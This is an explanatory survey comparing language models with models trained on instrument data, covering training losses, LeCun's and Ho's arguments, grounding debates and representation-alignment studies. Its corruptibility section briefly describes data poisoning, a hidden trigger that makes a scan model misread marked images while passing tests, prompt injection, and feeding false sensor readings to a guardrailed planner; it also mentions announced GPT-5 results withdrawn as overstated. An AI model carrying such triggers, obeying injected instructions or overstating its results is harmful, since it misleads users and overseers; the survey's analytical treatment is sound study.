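# Language models and models trained on sensor data in science and industry: grounding, reliability and corruptibility

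## Two ways of training a model, and the claims made for each

A language model is a network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are based on this method, and scientists and engineers now use them to search papers, write code and plan experiments. A domain model is a network trained mainly on one field's measurements, such as telescope images, medical scans or jet engine readings. Either kind can be a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

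Some researchers think a model trained on instrument readings should know its subject better, and make fewer mistakes about it, than a model trained on text. They reason that instruments respond to the world directly, while text is written by people who are sometimes wrong and sometimes dishonest. People sometimes add that a model trained on text is easier to corrupt, but that is a separate claim, and evidence for one may not support the other.

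### Predicting words and predicting pixels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token on the list. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, is

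$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

This recipe can also be used on data other than text. In *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cut galaxy images into ordered patches and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those patches. Some of the models worked like GPT and predicted each patch from the ones before it. Others worked like BERT, an older language model, and predicted hidden patches from the visible ones. *AstroCLIP* (2023) had already used this fill-in method on galaxy spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength.

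The loss has to change, though, because a pixel value is a quantity and there is no list of possible patches to choose from. The network puts out numbers, and the loss measures how far off they are. For an AstroPT model trained on images from the Euclid space telescope, the Euclid Collaboration's *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) gives patches of 16 by 16 pixels and a Huber loss:

$$L_{\text{meas}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i-\hat{y}_i), \qquad h(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\ \delta\,(|r|-\delta/2) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

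Here $y_i$ is the recorded value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted value, and $\delta$ is the threshold the researchers set between small and large errors. The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a single outlying pixel cannot dominate the sum. When the model is trained to fill in hidden patches, the sum runs over those patches.

An invented galaxy can illustrate both ways of training. The language model trains on the sentence "This galaxy is a faint red spiral." After the word "red", the model assigns "spiral" a probability of 0.6, so the loss at that word is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51. If it had assigned "spiral" a probability of only 0.05, the loss would have been about 3.0.

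The image example uses a patch shrunk to four pixels, with brightness values of 13, 19, 21 and 27. The Euclid recipe first rescales each patch to z-scores by subtracting the mean (here 20) and dividing by the standard deviation (here 5), which gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the model predicts −1.2, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the four losses with $\delta = 1$ are 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 1.0, and their average is 0.26. Nearly all of the loss comes from the last pixel, where the model perhaps missed the start of a spiral arm.

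The sentence about the galaxy records a person's classification. If that person was wrong, training pushes the language model towards the mistake. The image contains no classification, so the network has to learn the shape of a spiral arm by predicting its light correctly. But the pixel values depend on the camera, its calibration and the processing software, and training will teach the model a recurring detector fault as readily as a spiral arm. Both formulas reward predictions that match the recorded data, whether or not the data are accurate.

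The two losses also handle uncertainty differently. If "spiral" and "elliptical" are both plausible, the language model can split its probability between them. A network that must output one value per pixel minimizes its expected squared error by predicting the average of the possibilities, which may not look like any real galaxy.

Even so, AstroPT picked up some astronomical information by learning to predict pixels. Duraphe and colleagues trained models of 1 million to 100 million weights on 8.7 million galaxy images, froze them, and tested what a simple weighted sum could recover from each model's representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. Brightness in the red band became readable early in training and was the most strongly readable property. Redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to estimate distance, became readable later and less strongly.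 The specific star-formation rate, which compares a galaxy's new stars with its existing mass, was still barely readable after one pass through the data. Duraphe and colleagues point out that a property may be readable from the model even if the model doesn't use it. The "true" values they tested against were themselves inferences from astronomical catalogues.

### Grounding, reliability and corruptibility

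Grounding is a connection between a model's internal states and the things in the world they are about, beyond the relations among those states. In a language model, the representation of "redshift" is presumably close to those of "distance" and "spectrum". Philosophers still dispute whether anything connects these representations to actual receding galaxies.

Reliability is easier to study because it can be measured. Accuracy is how often a model is right, or how close it comes. Calibration is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model satisfies $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$, so about 80% of the scans it calls cancerous with 80% confidence are cancerous. Transfer is continued good performance after the instrument, population, site or task changes. Models often fail at transfer because they have learned a shortcut, a feature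 that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the thing being measured. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, a model can do nearly as well by recognising the machine as by recognising the disease.

A grounded model can still be unreliable. An oven thermometer in good contact with the oven may read ten degrees high, while a printed tide table can be accurate without any contact with the sea. Whether grounding improves reliability therefore has to be determined case by case.

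A system is corruptible if bad data or an adversary can easily make it give false or harmful outputs while it appears to work normally. This appearance of working normally distinguishes corruption from ordinary error. Users will notice that a model is unreliable if it fails on blurry scans, but a model that misreads only scans with a certain small mark in the corner may pass every test its owner runs. Someone can produce such behaviour by data poisoning, which means placing false or manipulated examples in the training data. Prompt injection happens during use, when an attacker hides instructions in material that the model was asked only to read, and the model follows them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, can also corrupt a model.

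### What "text-only" runs together

Critics who describe a system as text-only usually have a chatbot in mind, and a chatbot differs from a galaxy model in at least four ways. It learned from a different kind of data, and different people could add to or alter that data. It also takes instructions in ordinary language and can produce an enormous range of outputs, whereas a galaxy model may return one number. Any of these differences could explain why the two behave differently, and a system can have some of these features without the others.

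Outsiders can sometimes influence the sensor data a model is trained on. Meta trained its video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Critics of training on text want more camera data of this kind, yet anyone who can upload a video has some chance of contributing to it. A model trained only on text, meanwhile, could be harder for outsiders to reach. For example, a small classifier could learn to return fault codes from a factory's maintenance notes, and an outsider would have to get into the factory's records to tamper with it.

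| System | Kind of data | Who can write to it | Takes instructions in language | Range of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 2026 | Text, images, video | Anyone who publishes online | Yes | Text, code, actions through software tools |
| AstroPT | Telescope images | The survey's staff and whoever controls its processing software | No | Image patches, or a number read from the representation |
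| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images | Anyone whose video enters the collection | Only when joined to a language model | Representations; arm movements in the robot version |
| Maintenance-note classifier (imagined) | Text | The factory's own staff | No | One of a few fault codes |

A model's architecture is also separate from the kind of data it was trained on. scGPT uses the GPT design, but Tran reports in *From Data to Discovery* that it learned from data on more than 33 million cells. BioReason, from the same research group, joins a DNA model to a language model, which makes it hard to place in either category.

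The label fits the leading general models badly in any case. Their developers now train them on images as well as text, and also by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Models trained only on text are now mostly used as research controls, to measure what images add. A result about such a model, or about a small language model from 2023, is weak evidence about a 2026 chatbot unless someone repeats the test on the chatbot.

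### Ho's case: models that learn from instruments

Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute in New York, leads Polymathic AI, which began in 2023 with support from the Simons Foundation. She got the idea at a physics conference where people were excited about chatbots solving major scientific problems. Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* quotes her objection that the models learn from text, web images and YouTube videos and are "not grounded in physical reality". Her objection therefore applies to images and video as well as text. A holiday photograph is a measurement of a sort, but it doesn't record the pressure in a pipe or the spectrum of a star.

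Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues that scientific AI needs data from telescopes, temperature sensors, pressure sensors and medical imagers, drawn from many fields together because the same physics turns up in all of them. A model trained on plasma in a laboratory should then learn to model plasma in a star more easily. This can be checked by training one model on field A and then fine-tuning it on field B, training another on B alone with the same amount of computing, and comparing the two on B. Ho reports that small and some medium-sized tests in fluid dynamics have favoured the mixture, with simulations of biological fluids or oceans improving a model's work on aerodynamics or astrophysics. These results support training on many fields, but they don't show whether measurements are better than text, since the tests included no language model.

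Ho also acknowledges that the meaning of a measurement depends on the instrument, its calibration and the physical assumptions behind the processing. She wants the model to receive this information along with the data, and proposes passing the descriptions through a language model and adding the result to the input. Later she argues for a deep integration of language-based reasoning with scientific datasets.

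The word "measurement" applies even more loosely to some of Polymathic AI's own releases. AION-1, its astronomy model, learned from telescope images and spectra, but Walrus, its model of fluids, learned from 15 terabytes of simulations, which are computed from equations that physicists wrote down. Even if those equations are very good, a model trained on their output learns about the world indirectly, through human theory, so the contrast with learning from textbooks is less sharp than the slogan suggests.

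### LeCun's case: world models and safety by design

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta to found AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

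The best-known part of LeCun's argument, given on a slide in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), compares the data used to train a language model with the data a child takes in through sight. A typical language model trains on $3\times10^{13}$ tokens of about 3 bytes each, or $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person reading nine hours a day about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry roughly a byte per second, so the child has taken in $1.1\times10^{14}$ bytes, more than the language model.

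The arithmetic is correct, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The two totals differ by about a fifth, and the figure of one byte per fibre is a round number that could move the result either way. Bytes also measure volume rather than content, so each second of looking at a kitchen counts in full even though it is nearly the same as the last. The comparison does show that sight is an immense source of data that text-trained systems leave unused. It gives no reason to think that engine readings or galaxy images would teach a model what a child learns by looking around, moving and grabbing things.

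LeCun's technical argument is more interesting. Real measurements are continuous, noisy and full of detail that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind. A network that must predict every pixel wastes effort on such detail and produces a blur, for the averaging reason given earlier. His remedy is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns the visible part of the data, $x$, and the part to be predicted, $y$, into representations, and a predictor $P$ tries to get from the one to the other:

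$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y)\rVert^2 + \text{a penalty against collapse}$$

The encoder can discard whatever is unpredictable. Without the penalty, it would discard everything, because mapping all inputs to the same list of numbers makes the first term zero.

Advocates of measurement disagree about whether to use generative models. LeCun states in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data, and he advises colleagues to abandon generative models. Ho's stated aim was to build large generative models for science. AstroPT is a generative model of the type LeCun rejects, and its representation captured brightness and, less clearly, redshift. LeCun's claim is therefore too strong as worded, but AstroPT had trouble with star formation, so a milder claim, that prediction in representation space works better, could still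 be true. Eric Xing of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence takes a position between LeCun's and Ho's. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), he too thinks that written knowledge is not enough for practical skills, and compares relying on it to learning to swim from theory alone. But his group's PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, so that researchers can check the prediction against what happened.

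LeCun sees applications in industry and health care. He notes that a modern turbofan engine has over a thousand sensors and an Airbus A380 has 25,000. AMI Labs names industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and health care as fields where reliability, controllability and safety "really matter".

LeCun's argument about safety is the part of his case most relevant to corruption. In a talk in Paris, which Language Log transcribed, he called for systems "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". Language models rely on fine-tuning for safety. Developers train a chatbot to predict text and then train it further to decline certain requests, so its good behaviour is a learned tendency. LeCun proposes a planner that uses a world model, which predicts what state will follow from a given action, to try out sequences of actions and pick the one with the lowest total cost. The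 total includes a cost for failing at the task and further costs, which he calls guardrails, for entering forbidden states. A planner for a boiler would reject any plan whose predicted pressure crossed the limit, however well the plan met its production target.

This is a real difference in design, and an attacker could not use conversation to make such a planner ignore its pressure limit. But the limit protects the boiler only if the planner predicts the boiler's state correctly. If someone feeds the pressure sensor a false low reading, the planner can satisfy every guardrail inside its model while the actual boiler bursts. The benefit also comes from planning against explicit costs, not from training on sensor data, so it lends little support to the idea that measurements in themselves make a model safer. The design is also still a plan for a product. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI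 Labs' vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to a summary of TechCrunch's report in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### The reply: text is full of measurements

A great deal of text, however, consists of measurements that people have written down. Star catalogues, tables of boiling points, clinical trial reports and engine manuals all rely on readings that somebody took, and a model will be better at predicting the next number in a table of boiling points if it has learned something about boiling points. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* places GPT in a deeper cave than Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a wall, and argues that GPT still learns a lot about the world outside by overhearing them talk. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says in an interview covered by The Decoder's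 *OpenAI manager Weil* that GPT-5.2 has "read substantially every paper written in the last 30 years".

The other half of the reply is that general models keep getting better at science despite the supposed gaps in their training. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92% by OpenAI's count, while human experts scored roughly 70%. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* credits OpenAI with solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and more than 300 other open questions soon afterwards.

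This answers less of Ho and LeCun's case than it first seems. GPQA's questions are in words, so a high score shows command of what scientists have written, which neither of them denies. Mathematics doesn't rely on data from instruments, so results there don't answer them either. Weil's claims also call for some care, because in October 2025 he and colleagues announced that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems, then withdrew the posts after mathematicians showed that it had found existing solutions in old papers.

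Inc. Russia describes a chemistry project in which Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one combined Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, with Maria, a specialised platform that runs a robotic laboratory. The system chose its own line of research and planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Most of the first reactions gave poor results, and human chemists had to spot that some starting materials were incompatible. After corrections, the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. Evidently a general model can get information about the world from instruments during use, and not only from training. But the model needed both the instruments and the chemists, so the project gives each side some support.

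Training on measurements alone would not achieve everything Ho hopes for either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that a system trained on nineteenth-century electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but "would never have found radio", because radio came from Maxwell's equations, not from more data. The argument applies equally to a language model that only predicts text.

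### Corruptibility as a hypothesis

The claim that training on text makes a system easier to corrupt does not come from any single founding paper. It is best treated as a hypothesis that combines several related but more limited claims.

In Fast Company's *This is AI’s core architectural flaw*, Enrique Dans argues that language models know the world only through text, which includes propaganda, conspiracy theories and plain falsehoods from people of varying honesty. He concludes that the models lack grounding and that their hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, are a structural limitation, not just a bug. He comes close to claiming that an attacker could subvert them more easily than a model trained on sensor data, but he does not say this. His premise is also dated, since he calls text their "only input".

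A medicinal chemist writes in BioSpace's *AI will only revolutionize drug discovery and development* that irreproducible results in the literature "corrode the knowledge base of foundation models". This comes closer to a claim about corruptibility because it describes how bad text can enter a model unnoticed, but it doesn't involve anyone intending harm. The chemist also warns that hidden changes in cause and effect can distort machine learning even when the data are reproducible, which would affect a domain model just as much. AMI Labs' developers believe that grounding in real-world data could make AI more reliable and easier to control, according to Digital Watch's *New venture aims to build AI that understands the real world*. But making AI easier to control doesn't necessarily make it harder to corrupt, because anyone who gets hold of the controls can use them too.

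The hypothesis can be tested by separating the four properties in the table. If open web data is the weakness, a video model trained on public uploads should be about as easy to poison as a language model, and a language model trained on a closed archive should be harder to poison. If the weakness is taking instructions in language, prompt injection should work on any system that accepts them, including a medical-scan model connected to a chatbot, and should fail on any system that doesn't. A wide range of outputs mostly affects how much harm a corrupted model can do. A corrupted redshift estimator gives wrong distances, while a corrupted chatbot with access to software tools can send emails and run code.

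There is also reason to suspect the opposite of the hypothesis, because corrupted sensor data could well be harder to detect than false text. An editor who samples a text collection has a fair chance of noticing a false sentence, but hardly anyone could look at ten thousand vibration readings and see that somebody had altered thirty of them. Restricted access may still keep attackers from reaching the sensor data in the first place.

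## Whether text alone can connect a model to the world

The worry that a machine trained on text has no contact with reality is older than chatbots. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration, in which a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner can keep looking them up forever without finding out which one stands for a horse.

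Harnad had in mind programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes of words in a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the grounding problem still arises, because the model computes those vectors only from text.

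### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented the best-known modern version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks or bytes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view of meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

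In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how one of the two will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the person at the other end reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't give a useful answer, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

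The argument has four premises: the octopus receives only the form of language, meaning is a relation between that form and something outside language, nobody can learn that relation from form alone, and an unfamiliar situation will show that the octopus has not learned it.

The claim that the system gets only form is true of text-only models but not of the leading chatbots. Even for a text-only model, the comparison is a little unfair, because the octopus overhears two people, while a language model is trained on the writing of millions, some of whom have described bears, sticks and how to use a stick against a bear.

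Whether meaning requires a relation to something outside language depends partly on how meaning is defined. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone who wants to know what a prime minister is needs to learn about parliaments and elections, and would learn little from meeting one. On this view, a language model can have the part of meaning that supports inference but lack the part that picks out objects. The argument works better for words like "prime minister" than for words like "red", and science needs both kinds.

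In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues studied mathematically whether form alone can teach meaning. Their learner sees expressions and assertions about them, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions have equal values. It has to build representations that match whenever two expressions mean the same. It can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If values vary with context, as they do for "she" or "here", the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. The standard is strict, since a model that judged sameness of meaning correctly 99% of the time would fail it and still be very useful. The task also concerns relations within the language, so even a successful learner might have states that aren't about anything.

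Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the same premise on different grounds. They accept that a language model receives only text, but people produced this text while talking about things. Most people who mention Napoleon or black holes have never perceived either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) recounts a version of their main example, in which Lucy has never met the mathematician Peano and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to Peano when she uses his name, because she learned it from people who used it to refer to him. A language model also learned its words from people who used them to refer to things.

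The 2025 paper objects that Lucy can intend to talk about Peano, whoever he was, so her case is not evidence about a system without intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection, and the dispute depends on what sort of intention, if any, reference requires. An engineer may not need the answer, because a system that refers to something can still be wrong about it, as Lucy is about Peano.

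Current chatbots give sensible advice when asked the bear question from Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, but their training data probably includes a good deal of writing about that experiment. A fairer test asks about plain physical facts that people seldom write down.

### What models know about the senses

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, researchers led by Qihui Xu at Ohio State University compared existing human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered qualities such as how strongly a word involves smell or the use of the hands. The models agreed best with people on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory ones, and worst on bodily movement. Models trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings. Critics of text-only training would predict this pattern, but the ratings record how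 people think of things, so a model can disagree with them without being wrong about the things themselves.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PerceptualQA, a test of 1,400 multiple-choice questions on sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. All the questions are in words, so text-only models can take the same test as vision-language models, which also accept images as input. Four of the vision-language models tested were built on text-only models that also took the test.

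| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.89% |

Images raised scores by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, while a group of seven graduate students scored 86%.

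The scores for separate senses are more surprising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 91.63% of the questions on sound, touch, taste and smell, slightly more than the students' 88%, although it was presumably never trained on taste or smell data. On sight, where it did have training data, it scored 60% against the students' 85.2%, probably because many of the visual questions require imagining a change, such as which way a 3 faces when cut in half. People write that pineapples are rougher than bananas, but they rarely describe what half a 3 looks like, and captioned photographs don't teach it either. The weak visual scores therefore probably reflect poor spatial reasoning more than a lack of sensory facts.

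Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on text questions from their test, which raised its score from 58.21% to 79.29%, about nine times the average gain from images. But GPT-4o mini's original training had included images, the new questions resembled the ones used for fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

All of these models are at least a generation old, so the study is weak evidence about a chatbot of 2026. It does show that adding an image encoder to an already trained language model is a poor way to teach it about the physical world. Earlier work on small models had suggested that images and text can partly substitute for each other. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas found in 2023 that images helped a model learn word meanings mainly when it had little text to learn from.

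People blind from birth are a human parallel. They learn a good deal about shape, texture and size from what others tell them, but Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which blind adults had much more trouble than sighted adults sorting animals by colour. Unlike a text-only model, blind people can also learn about the world through touch and hearing.

### Laying pictures over words

A different kind of experiment ignores a model's answers and compares its representations with those of a model trained on images. In 2024, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, did this with fourteen language models and fourteen vision models. For each concept, say a lemon, they averaged the vectors a vision model gave to many lemon photographs. They then averaged the vectors a language model gave to the word in Wikipedia sentences. If $A$ holds the picture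 vectors and $B$ the word vectors, they looked for the rotation (or reflection) $\Omega$ that best lays one set over the other:

$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R}\ \lVert RA - B\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to } R^\top R = I$$

The condition on $R$ allows the map to rotate the vectors but not stretch them, so a good fit requires the two sets to have nearly the same shape already. Li and colleagues found the rotation using 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest by rotating each new picture vector into the language space and checking whether the right word was among the nearest of 79,059 candidates.

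With the best pair, the vision model ResNet-152 and the language model OPT-30B, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64.1% of concepts. It was among the nearest ten for about a third and was the nearest word for about one in twenty. A control that used only word length and frequency placed the right word in the nearest 100 for 0.6% of concepts, and one that shuffled the words did so for 0.1%. Larger language models did better. But a neighbourhood of 100 words is roughly a broad category, so a typical success places a lemon among the fruits without identifying it as a lemon.

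Even if the two kinds of model had separate training data, they had human choices in common as well as the world, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that the models had only the world in common. ImageNet, the source of the pictures, also sorts them into named classes, and ResNet was trained on such classes. Li and colleagues consider the MAE vision models the strongest evidence because they were trained without labels, but these matched the language models less well than the other two types did. Still, a score hundreds of times above the shuffled control is hard to explain unless text carries a lot of information about how visible things resemble one another.

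### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalize from observations of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hold that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, with pictures and sentences as shadows of the same objects. If the hypothesis is right, a language model would gain some grounding in the visual world without training on images, and Ho and LeCun's objection would be much weaker.

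Their measure of agreement is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take $n$ pictures with their captions, give the pictures to model $A$ and the captions to model $B$, and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented case with five objects and $k=1$.

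| Object | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball | Lemon | No |
| Lemon | Orange | Orange | Yes |
| Basketball | Orange | Bus | No |
| Bus | Lorry | Lorry | Yes |
| Lorry | Bus | Bus | Yes |

The vision model puts the orange beside the basketball because they look alike. The language model puts it beside the lemon, and it puts the basketball near the bus because teams travel by bus. Three of the five objects have the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 here.

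Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and $k=10$. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and longer captions also raised agreement. The highest agreement score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They say they don't know whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods make the similarity of two items' vectors approach the items' pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

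$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle \approx \log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + \text{constant}$$

If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the co-occurrence probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences, and both models would learn the same similarities. Colours come close to this. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the layout of colours that people perceive, both from words that occur together and from colours that occur together in images. Most things do not come as close, because a caption leaves out nearly everything in the picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when observations lose information.

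### What is left after the 2026 criticisms

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can look alike merely because they are large. Longer vectors produce more similarity by chance under some measures. Deeper networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deep network gets more chances at a lucky one. The remedy is to shuffle the captions many times and recompute the score for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a value that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

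$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

This correction removed most of the convergence found by measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors at once. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models grow more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

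In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even that vision and language models agree about which items are neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set, and there may be few vehicles to match with a picture of a car, so both models may pick the same ones. In a set of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

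A larger set makes the test harder for any two models, so the fall is weak evidence on its own. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when $k$ was kept at 1% of the set's size. Text and images therefore seem to give models similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. More detailed captions closed only part of the gap, and going beyond 100 to 250 words helped little.

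The 55 language models that Koepke and colleagues tested included newer ones. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with DINOv2 in the way the 2024 trend predicted, though the trend partly continued when models were compared on tests closer to plain text prediction. This matters for any claim that scale alone will make up for missing images, and even more for scientific measurement, where the useful information is often a fine difference between two objects of the same type.

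### The same galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy allows a test that captions don't, because different kinds of telescopes observe the same galaxies and astronomers have independent estimates of the galaxies' properties. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models on images from the James Webb Space Telescope and two ground-based surveys, and on spectra from the DESI instrument. Most of the models had been trained on everyday pictures. Without changing any of the models, the researchers tested how well each representation captured redshift, stellar mass and specific star-formation rate for 45,000 galaxies, using the same kind of test as Duraphe and colleagues.

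Models that captured these properties better also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. Within families of models, the correlation between the two was about 0.7 on each of the three sets of images. Agreement measured by CKA, which compares the whole arrangement, showed no such link. Neighbour agreement between ground-based images and DESI spectra also rose with the quality of the image model, though the model used for the spectra had reportedly never been trained on images. Similar-looking pixels can't explain that rise, so the physical properties of the galaxies are the best candidate.

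DINOv3 and PaliGemma 2 were exceptions. The DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one large teacher model, and the larger ones resembled the teacher more and other models less. In PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, using a larger language component with the same image encoder did not improve how well physical properties could be recovered.

AstroPT's results were in line with those of the general vision models, even though it was trained on galaxies. This is evidence, at least for images, against the idea that a model must be trained on a field's own measurements. It doesn't show that text is enough, because Borrell and colleagues tested no text-only language model, and the models with a language component still received the galaxies as pictures. Someone would have to give a text-only model written descriptions of the same galaxies to find out how much of this structure the descriptions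 preserve.

### Why agreement does not prove reference

Even if further tests found close agreement, the five objects show why that wouldn't settle what a model's states are about. If we swapped "bus" and "lorry" throughout the language model, its state for buses would respond to lorries and vice versa. Each would still be the other's nearest neighbour and the score would still be 0.6, but the model would have the two vehicles the wrong way round. In a large and irregular collection such swaps would usually show up, because few objects have exactly the same relations to everything else. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point about matching two models without captions, which works only if each model's own structure is distinctive enough to identify which items correspond. But in the usual tests, people decide which caption goes with which picture, so they supply the disputed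 link between word and thing themselves.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds an older difficulty from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when a dog is present, and sometimes when a horse is present in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in bad light". It also correlates with the pattern of light on the retina, so it might represent that instead. We can't tell from correlations which of these the state represents, and agreement between two models can't settle the question either, because it is another correlation.

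Sensors do not remove this difficulty. A state in a galaxy model may rise with redshift, but dust also reddens galaxies, and a detector fault might have the same effect. Even though the model has as much contact with the sky as Ho could require, it is still unclear which of these the state is about.

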